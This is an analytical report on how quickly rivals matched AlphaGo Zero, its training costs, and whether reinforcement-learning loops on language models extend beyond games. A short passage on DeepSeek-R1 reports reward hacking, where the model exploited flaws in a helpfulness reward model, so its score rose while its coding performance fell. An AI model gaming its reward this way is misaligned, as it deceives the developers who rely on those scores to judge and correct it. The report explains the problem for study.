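Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968, beginner level to 1987 at the latest, and superhuman play to 2017. Go programs therefore took at least 30 years to cross the human range. The early dates are informed guesses, because the first programs rarely played in tournaments. DeepMind covered only the last part of that range, going from low professional level to well beyond the best player in about two years.

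Brundage makes one observation that supports Yudkowsky's view more than Christiano's. He suggests that if DeepMind had started the same project 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken the program from amateur to superhuman in a single step. Chips improve whether or not anyone is working on a given problem, so a field neglected for long enough may make a larger jump when somebody finally applies modern hardware to it.

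The adjustment for hardware also works much less well for the later AlphaGo Zero, which beat AlphaGo Lee while playing on a twelfth as many of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Extra hardware during play can't explain that result, though extra hardware during training might explain part of it.

### What AlphaGo Zero cost to train

The "4 TPUs" in many press reports were the ones AlphaGo Zero used in matches. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017), a post on the blog Modern Descartes, calls this the wrong number to focus on. Training required millions of games, and DeepMind didn't publish how many machines produced them.

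The number can be estimated from figures that DeepMind did publish. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) starts from the 4.9 million games of the three-day run, assumes an average of 211 moves per game, and uses the reported thinking time of 0.4 seconds per move:

4,900,000 games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 414 million seconds of play

414 million seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds in 72 hours ≈ 1,595 machines

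1,595 machines × 4 TPUs ≈ 6,380 TPUs

6,380 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 an hour ≈ $3.0 million

The price is the rate Google charged outside customers to rent a TPU in March 2018. The 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network twice as deep, so each move probably took about twice as long. That puts the cost of the run at about $35 million.

This calculation assumes that each machine played one game at a time and kept four TPUs busy with it. The Modern Descartes post does almost the same calculation with rounder numbers but counts one TPU per game, which gives about 2,000 TPUs. The post reports that Aja Huang confirmed this figure. Although that confirmation is second-hand, the higher estimate has none, so 2,000 is probably closer to the truth. With 2,000 TPUs at the same rental price, the short run would cost about $0.9 million and the long one about $11 million.

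Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses a different method. It divides the estimated number of calculations in the training run by the number that a dollar's worth of hardware performs over two years of use. For AlphaGo Zero, this gives only $1.5 million. Epoch AI also cites an estimate of $2.8 million, which uses the same count of calculations.

Epoch AI suspects that its own figure is too low, partly because Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told *Wired* in 2017 that the hardware used in training had cost as much as $35 million. Epoch AI infers that the training cost at least about half that, or $17 million. This seems too high, because Hassabis was apparently giving the purchase price of the chips, which DeepMind could keep using. If they lasted two years, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere, 40 days of use would account for only about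 $1.9 million of that price.

A company that already owned the chips gave up perhaps a few million dollars' worth of computing time. An outsider would have had to spend $35 million on similar hardware or pay a very large rental bill. Neither sum includes salaries, failed experiments or the preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the search.

Even the low estimate was very high for 2017. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero cost about 5,000 times as much as the trend for notable AI systems at the time, and that no system broke its cost record for about four years. Its training run was the most expensive in AI up to that point, and the small team of a few dozen people couldn't have done the same work in 2017 without a large company behind them.

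### Companies first, volunteers later

DeepMind published the method in October 2017 but did not release the trained network, so anyone who wanted an equally strong program had to train one. A University of Alberta course page, *what we don't know*, lists details missing from the paper, including the hardware used for training and how DeepMind tuned the many settings. These settings can affect whether such a network learns at all.

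DeepMind was also the first to improve on the program, with AlphaZero, which it announced that December in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

The Chinese company Tencent was close behind. Its program Fine Art won a computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017, seven months before the AlphaGo Zero paper. In January 2018, Fine Art beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie after giving him a head start of two stones. A program that wins on those terms is very probably stronger than any human, although a single game is weak evidence. Tencent also released a second program, PhoenixGo. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing AI, describes it as a strong program with AlphaGo Zero's design and notes that Tencent released a trained network too.

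In May 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of DeepMind's system. Its paper has seven authors. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), the program reached superhuman level after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs and beat professional players. Facebook used Nvidia chips that anyone with enough money could buy, which weakens Yudkowsky's suggestion that DeepMind's lead depended on Google's own chips.

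People without a company's chips took longer. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in late 2017, and volunteers ran its training games on their own GPUs. It took more than a year to reach the top level. Bugs added to the delay by slowing learning during the first 10–15% of the run. Leela Zero also trained on some games from ELF OpenGo's networks, which were stronger than its own at the time. Facebook had released ELF OpenGo, and this probably helped Leela Zero learn faster, though the group could never have paid for Facebook's training run.

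### How one programmer cut the cost

The largest saving came from David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street's *Accelerating self play learning in Go* describes how Wu began experimenting with Go outside work, collected ideas he could test only with real training runs, and got the company's help to run them. When the first results came out in early 2019, his program, KataGo, had reached the level of a strong professional and was possibly superhuman.

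*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes a later, longer run of KataGo. The program started from random play and trained for 19 days on an average of about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. It then won between 60% and 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which had used 50 times as much compute in training.

Wu tested six groups of changes by removing one at a time from shorter runs and measuring how much longer KataGo then needed to reach the same strength:

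| Change to the training loop | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Search deeply on some moves and briefly on the rest | 1.37 times as long |
| Make the search try more moves, then drop the bad ones from the training targets | 1.25 times |
| Let the network use information from the whole board at once | 1.60 times |
| Also predict the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Also predict the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
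| Give the network some facts specific to Go | 1.55 times |

KataGo's first change was to search deeply on about a quarter of its moves, search briefly on the rest, and train only on the positions it had searched deeply. The brief searches let it play more games, which helps the network learn to judge positions because each game yields only one result to learn from. The deep searches were needed because a brief search rarely finds a better move than the network's first guess, and so gives the network little to imitate.

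Predicting who owns each point helps for a different reason. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss, so the network needs many such games to learn it. Comparing its prediction for each point with the final position shows where the mistake was.

The six factors multiply to about 9. The four that don't depend on Go multiply to about 3.6, and the two that Wu classes as specific to the game multiply to about 2.6. The full saving is more than 5 times as large as these measured gains combined. Wu suspects that the short tests understate the gains, because several were still growing when the tests ended, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in software and hardware. None of the six changes is a breakthrough on the scale of the original loop. This part of the history looks more like Hanson's many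 small improvements, except that one person found or adapted most of them.

Wu released KataGo's code and trained networks. People have since used the code to train programs to strong amateur level on a single GPU within days. Lantz writes in *Go lives* that the public still donates computing power to KataGo's training.

### The rebuild of 2026

The cheapest version so far comes from Eric Jang, who used to lead AI work at the robotics company 1X Technologies. He spent two months early in 2026 rebuilding AlphaGo with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant (Jang, 2026). He says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that he had a donated computing budget of $10,000 and spent about $4,000 of it on exploration and $3,000 on the final training run. Jang reports in an online tutorial that his program, AutoGo, won 80 of 104 games against a recent KataGo network in April.

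Jang trained AutoGo to beat KataGo by playing against it, whereas DeepMind had no superhuman opponent to practise against, so his result isn't a repeat of AlphaGo Zero for $3,000. When the podcast was recorded, he was still checking whether the same set-up could learn from random play. Jang says that being first always takes much more compute than catching up, because latecomers can use existing programs as a shortcut.

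AutoGo's 77% win rate against KataGo also can't show how strong it is in general, because AutoGo trained against KataGo. The program that found KataGo's ring weakness had trained against it too, and it beat KataGo in nearly every game but lost to human amateurs. Nothing suggests that AutoGo is that lopsided.

AI help clearly saved labour. According to Jang, Claude could run almost any experiment he described and was very good at adjusting settings to improve a score. It was poor at choosing the next experiment and at noticing when a line of work had reached a dead end. Jang often had to find faults in the system by asking Claude the right question, so the project still depended on someone who knew the field well.

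Jang's tutorial compares the chip-hours that each project used for training: 40,000 for AlphaGo Lee, 464,000 for AlphaGo Zero, 12,000 for KataGo and a preliminary 3,000 for AutoGo. The AlphaGo Zero figure is based on an estimate of 6,380 TPUs. With 2,000 TPUs it would be 144,000, which is 12 times KataGo's total instead of 39 times. A 2026 chip does much more calculation per hour than a 2017 chip, so part of AutoGo's apparent efficiency comes from faster chips.

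Chess provides better evidence that the full loop now takes little computing power. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from random play for two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The program scored 53% against a version of Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move. That is far beyond casual human play but well short of repeating AlphaZero's result, since AlphaZero's opponent examined about 60 million positions per second.

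### How long the lead lasted

| Program | Builder | Training hardware | Months after October 2017 | Evidence of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | Thousands of TPUs | 2 | Beat three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| Fine Art | Tencent | Not known | 3 | Beat Ke Jie after giving two stones, in one game |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook, seven authors | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | 7 | Beat professional players |
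| Leela Zero | Pascutto and volunteers | Donated GPUs for over a year | 12 to 16 | Later networks well above ELF OpenGo |
| KataGo, first results | Wu, with Jane Street's help | Far less than ELF OpenGo | 16 | Strong professional, possibly superhuman |
| KataGo, 19-day run | Wu, with Jane Street's help | About 27 GPUs | 37 at most | Won 60–64% against ELF OpenGo |
| AutoGo | Jang, with AI coding help | About 3,000 GPU-hours | 102 | Won 77% against KataGo, after training against it |

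The last column can't be turned into a single ranking. Only DeepMind could play against AlphaGo Zero, so no outside program has been tested against it directly, and Jang says he isn't certain whether KataGo is stronger. Wins against professionals show that a program is superhuman, but not by how much. Even the comparison between Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo wasn't on equal terms, because Wu let both examine the same number of positions, but Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep and so did more calculation for each one.

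The evidence therefore shows roughly when others passed the best humans, but not when they matched AlphaGo Zero. Others passed the best humans three months after the AlphaGo Zero paper if one game by Fine Art is enough evidence, or seven months after it if ELF OpenGo is the standard.

Counting from the paper understates DeepMind's lead, because DeepMind was ahead before it published. AlphaGo Master was beating top professionals in January 2017. Tencent showed superhuman play about 12 months later, and Facebook about 16 months later. Counting from the win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 adds another ten months, although AlphaGo Lee was much weaker than the programs that followed.

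The later entries also had a fixed level of play to match, because DeepMind turned to other games and problems after AlphaZero. If it had kept a large team on Go, its rivals might have stayed behind for longer.

### Idea, chips or skill

The idea alone did little to protect DeepMind's lead. Anthony and colleagues had found the training loop independently, and the residual network design was already public. But for most of 2017, only DeepMind had proof that the two worked together at full scale in Go.

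Chips made a bigger difference. Facebook and the volunteers behind Leela Zero could read the same paper, but Facebook had thousands of GPUs and took seven months, while the volunteers took more than a year. Facebook also had paid researchers who had worked on Go since 2015, so chips may not explain the whole gap. Still, a large company can do 74 GPU-years of computing in a couple of weeks, while hobbyists would need a very long time.

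The advantage of having more chips then faded, mostly because methods improved. Within about three years of the paper, Wu's better methods needed about 98% less GPU time than Facebook had used. He built on published work by DeepMind, Facebook, the Leela Zero project and others. AutoGo in turn draws on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. Each group started from what the previous one had released, so the computing power needed fell much faster than it would have if everyone had worked alone.

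Yudkowsky also attributed DeepMind's lead to its people's skill at making existing ideas work. The bugs in Leela Zero and the settings missing from DeepMind's paper support him, because they show how much practical knowledge the method needed. But enough people had that knowledge, or could acquire it within a year or so, that it didn't keep others from catching up.

If DeepMind had published nothing about AlphaGo Zero, rivals would still have had the first AlphaGo paper, from January 2016, residual networks, and the training loop that Anthony and colleagues had described. Fine Art won its tournament in Tokyo with no help from DeepMind beyond that first AlphaGo paper. Rivals would not have known that human games were unnecessary or that merging the two networks helped, but they could have discovered both by experiment. A delay of several months to two years seems plausible, but there is no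 way to measure it.

Secrecy also did not stop others from reproducing a smaller idea. Wu mentions a Chinese program called Golaxy that seemed able to predict the score of a game, although its developers had apparently never published how. Wu drew on other teams' published work to train KataGo to do the same.

Keeping the whole program secret would have been harder. A Go program builds a reputation through the games it plays, and AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins showed every rival that much stronger play was possible. Paying for 2,000 GPUs is easier to justify when you know the problem can be solved. A lab that uses an AI only for its own research doesn't give rivals that evidence.

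DeepMind's lead in Go also didn't help it get further ahead. A program that plays Go better can't design a better network or a faster chip, so DeepMind's researchers had to make each improvement themselves while rivals caught up. The sixteen-month lead gave DeepMind time for several famous victories but little else. If the system had been improving its own abilities, the same sixteen months could have put DeepMind much further ahead.

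## Whether training loops work outside games

A Go program can't use its skill for anything but Go. A small team could get far ahead with a training loop only if the loop also worked on subjects such as mathematics, software and science. Language models now provide a test of this. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, one of the first language models trained on a large scale by having its answers scored, and other labs soon built similar ones.

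### What stands in for the game

A training loop for Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator, an unambiguous winner and an opponent that improves as the learner does. Developers training a language model have to find substitutes for these.

The rules of Go allow at most 361 placements and a pass on each turn. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from about 100,000, and nothing stops it from writing a false deduction. Code is stricter, since a program with a syntax error won't run. Mathematics can be just as strict if the model writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step. Laws and customs apply to contract negotiations, but they don't define a list of legal moves.

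A Go program can play out a position thousands of times, and the simulated stones behave exactly like real ones. Mathematics hardly needs a simulator, because all the work can be done in writing. A computer can check code by running it, but large projects take a long time to test. For that reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek did little of this training on software engineering, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Open-ended work such as negotiation is harder still, because nobody can replay a negotiation from the middle to see whether a different offer would have worked.

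Outside games, there is often no certain winner, so developers use verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. This can reward a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training because their correctness was too hard to determine. For code, the program runs a set of tests. DeepSeek had an earlier model write tests for programming-contest problems, discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, and selected the remaining tests that caught known faulty solutions. An essay or a business plan has no such test, so developers rely on human judgement or on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people or other models prefer.

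In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the games stay close however good the program gets. A fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as the learner improves. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the same mathematics problems 20 times over. The share of training spent on problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%.

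### Many answers and one score each

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually starts from a language model that has already learned to predict human text. Without any further training, this is called a base model. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ. A program gives each answer a reward, r, of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer then gets an "advantage", A, which compares it with the rest of the group:

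A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

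DeepSeek also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and adds a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model. It replaces that copy every 400 steps.

For a language model, the improvement step is writing and scoring many answers, and the imitation step is making the good ones more likely. The model learns less from each answer than AlphaGo Zero learned from each game. AlphaGo Zero's search produced a better target for every move, but a language model gets one score for a whole answer, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and the score doesn't show which tokens mattered.

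Jang gives an example from Go in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Two equally good programs play 100 games of 300 moves, and one wins 51 of them because it found a single better move. Training a program to copy the winner's moves then gives it one useful example among about 30,000 moves. This can still work with millions of games, but it is slow. Search avoids the problem because it looks for a better move in each position, regardless of who wins the game.

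Jang explains why AlphaGo Zero's kind of search transfers poorly to language. Its formula depends on how many times the program has tried each move, but a language model will almost never produce the same line of thought twice, so the counts contain little information. The formula may also favour obvious next thoughts that are correct but don't help to solve the problem. In Go, the search can stop long before the end of the game because the network is good at evaluating positions, but an unfinished argument is much harder to evaluate.

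Google researchers tried using search trees for reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and Jang says it is not yet clear how well this works. He expects search to suit mathematics better than a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often back up and try another path. Language models already do something like this without a tree, by writing out one approach, abandoning it and starting another.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, has a way of measuring how little a single score teaches. If a model is right with probability p, the average information in a verdict of right or wrong, in bits, is

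H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit of information on average, when the chance of success is one half. At a 1% chance of success, it gives about 0.08 bits. An untrained model that has to guess one particular token out of 100,000 gets about 0.0002 bits per guess. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a game between two very weak players has a winner. A language model that starts from random text will practically never write a correct solution, so there is nothing to reinforce. Longer tasks make the problem worse, since an agent may have to do the equivalent of two days' work before it gets one result.

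### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The closest parallel to AlphaGo Zero is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek announced in January 2025 and described in *Nature* later that year. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model learns from worked solutions. It gave the model only the questions and two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places.

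The "Zero" in R1-Zero is a little misleading, because the model began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Those included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as many answers that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted online. In this respect R1-Zero is more like AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, than like AlphaGo Zero.

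| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 512 (16 for each of 32 questions) |
| Hardware | 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | About $202,000 |
| AIME 2024 score before | 15.6% |
| AIME 2024 score after | 77.9% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, where every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's final score was well above the human competitors' average. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question, the score rose to 86.7%.

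The whole run used about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. As training went on, the answers became much longer and the model checked its own work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. The researchers doubled the maximum answer length after step 8,200, and both scores and answer lengths jumped.

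A team of a few dozen people could afford $202,000, but that figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost far more. R1-Zero also improved much less through its training loop than AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves. R1-Zero started as a model trained on a large part of the internet and became very good at competition problems, but OpenAI's o1 had already reached that level.

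### New ability or better aim

R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't, or it may only have learned to give the right answer more often when the base model could already find it. If training only does the second, the loop will stop producing gains once the model reliably gives the answers its base model could find. To go further, a team would need a better base model, which is the expensive part.

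Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with a probability of about 92%. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on competition mathematics it hadn't trained on:

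| Training steps | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. When the researchers read its solutions to 25 very hard problems from a simpler test, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

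Yue and colleagues suspect that the base model both makes the training possible and limits it. Its knowledge of human text helps it make sensible attempts, some of which succeed. Attempts very different from that text are likely to be nonsense and get no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does. Older game-playing programs used methods that rewarded them for trying unfamiliar things. According to *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), it is unclear which of these methods, if any, will work at the scale of a modern language model.

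Chen and colleagues object that pass@256 is bound to make this kind of training look bad. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it no longer solves some other problems. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training set raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

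They then found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though a larger number stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. In their set-up, a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, so the model can learn to avoid what it has already tried. This is good evidence that a falling total can hide real gains, but it doesn't show that the gains are large.

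#### Training for longer, and in stages

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a new ability. It turned an old computer game, *Manufactoria*, into a programming language that no model could have seen before. In the game, players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved none of the test puzzles from one family, with 128 attempts at each.

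Ordinary training failed, because an answer had to pass every test to earn a reward and no answer ever did. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally passed every test. They then switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it could solve the whole family of puzzles.

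Someone who stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that the method didn't work. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier project that trained a model for much longer than usual and expanded what it could do on puzzles the base model was bad at. But extra training doesn't always add much. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs mostly taught a model to format its answers properly. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, counting answers in any format. In the same work, a small model got 29 school-level problems right only after training, but its base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

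Other researchers have studied the models' internal representations, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were absent early in training but present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. These results are compatible, since training may change some representations and not others.

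#### Problems just out of reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of why the experiments disagree. Nobody knows exactly what a commercial base model was trained on, so they trained very small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

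Extra training on problems of 7 to 10 operations improved the single-attempt score but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Problems of 11 to 14 operations were just beyond what the models knew, a range Zhang and colleagues call the "edge of competence". Training on them did raise pass@128, and the improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations. Training directly on the longest problems was much less effective because the models almost never solved one.

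Training can give a model a new ability by making it more reliable at steps it already knows. If a model gets each step of a 100-step solution right 90% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would probably fail all 256 attempts in a test like Yue's. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that training on simple steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning that its base model never produced.

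The two sides are partly arguing about what it means for a base model to be able to solve a problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle the base model can produce anything. The important question is which problems it can solve with a realistic amount of compute. A model trained with the paper's modified method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither its base model nor a model with ordinary training had solved, and the base model gave those correct solutions very low probabilities.

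How far a training loop can go outside games still depends partly on the base model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when a model is rewarded only for the final outcome, improving well beyond the base model can require exponentially many checks in the worst case. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that success depends heavily on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Developers can extend what the model can learn to solve by allowing more attempts, training for longer or choosing problems of the right difficulty. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) instead mixes parts of an expert's solution into the model's own reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. This works, but it relies on human examples, which AlphaGo Zero did not need.

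A training loop can therefore improve a language model beyond its starting point, but so far only for short stretches and with a steady supply of suitable problems. This makes a sudden leap by a small team less likely than the Go result suggests, unless the system can also produce the problems.

#### What AI has proved since

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which have improved much faster. By late 2026, AI had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had written down the solutions, so a model can't have learned them from human text. This rules out the strongest sceptical view, that language models only repeat arguments people have already made. These results don't show how much the training loop contributed, because the best systems also rely on better base models, long reasoning and software tools.

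These solutions also weaken Byrnes's argument for a small team, because they make it harder to doubt, as he did, that language models would find his missing algorithm on their own. But finding an algorithm is a different task from proving a theorem. Software can check a formal proof line by line, but testing a new learning algorithm requires experiments.

### Models that write their own problems

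If a loop needs problems at the edge of the model's ability, it would help to have the model write them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both write problems and solve them. Each problem has a short program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives the stated output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check the answer, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

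The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. The reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem solved in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75. The problems therefore have to get harder as the solver improves, roughly as the equally matched opponent does in Go.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained in this way improved by about 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, though it had practised only on code. This is evidence that a skill can carry over from one checkable subject to another. But the model again began from human text, and its problems were limited to things a computer can run. A model that sets its own problems may also miss its own weaknesses, as KataGo did in Go, because it never practises the kinds of problem it doesn't generate.

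Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which developers keep a large pool of problems, test the model on them from time to time, and train it on those it fails in a single attempt but solves when given many. As the model improves, it starts to solve problems that it once failed however many attempts it got, so the loop can continue as long as the pool contains harder problems that a program can check.

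### Tasks that no program can check

Most work has no answer key, but a training loop might still produce general ability if practice on mathematics and code made a model better at everything else. DeepSeek's results allow a rough test of this, because the company published benchmark scores for several stages in the development of DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. One stage used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. A later stage added general requests, for which reward models scored the answers.

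| Test | Reasoning stage, before → after | Mixed stage, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 71.7 → 72.0 | 78.1 → 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult open-ended requests) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

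DeepSeek's reasoning stage added 15 points in mathematics, but very little carried over to open-ended requests, where one of two scores rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4. The large gains there came later, when DeepSeek trained on such requests directly.

Some of those later gains may come from learning to produce answers that language models rate highly. Another language model judges the answers in both open-ended tests, and DeepSeek had built its reward model for helpfulness from a language model's judgements, using the same prompt format as ArenaHard. This can't explain all of the improvement, because in January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 also shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking based on votes by people who didn't know which model they were judging.

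A more serious problem with reward models is that they only approximate what people want, so their scores become less reliable the more a loop optimizes against them. DeepSeek's researchers found that with continued training, the score from their helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. They therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the mixed stage's 1,700 steps. AlphaGo Zero could train for 40 days because its reward, winning at Go, remained an accurate measure throughout.

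Skills carry over better between closely related tasks. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Models that had practised with rotating balls and rotating boxes separately could handle both together, though less well as the tasks became more complex. They did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position that makes the ball repeat the same path forever.

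Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to use its arithmetic in word problems with an unfamiliar setting only if the model had already had some exposure to that setting. The training failed when the setting made up none of the original training text, or only 0.1% of it. At 1%, it worked even on the longest problems, although the model had previously seen only the simplest examples in that setting. Large language models have read at least a little about nearly every kind of work, so this is a reason to expect more carry-over from them than from a program that has only played Go. However, the experiment used tiny models and artificial problems, and a program could check every answer, even in the new setting.

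DeepSeek's researchers expect machines trained in a loop to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check, however complex. For other tasks, such as writing, they call scaling up this training an open challenge. Much valuable work falls between these two kinds of task. A program can measure whether a new chip design runs faster or a new training method produces a better model, but each measurement may take days and a great deal of compute.

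## How much compute and engineering a lead takes today

Trials of that kind account for much of what AI companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million, went on the final training runs that produced the models OpenAI released. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

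The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They showed $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion as one year's share of research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the full cost of that research compute at $2 billion. Final runs would be 12% of the total if the cost was spread over one year and 8% if it was spread over three, so this assumption has little effect on their share. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, would cost about $350 million.

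Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about its video models, and without those models it would be about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

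A team that copies a known method can skip many of the failed trials it would have to run to develop a new idea.

Epoch AI has also divided the spending of three companies between compute and people, in millions of dollars:

| | Compute for research and development | Compute to run models for users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900, including other costs | |
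| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 |

Compute makes up more than half of total costs in each case, although the Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less reliable than those for the other two. Keeping staff to a few dozen people therefore reduces only the smaller part of a company's costs.

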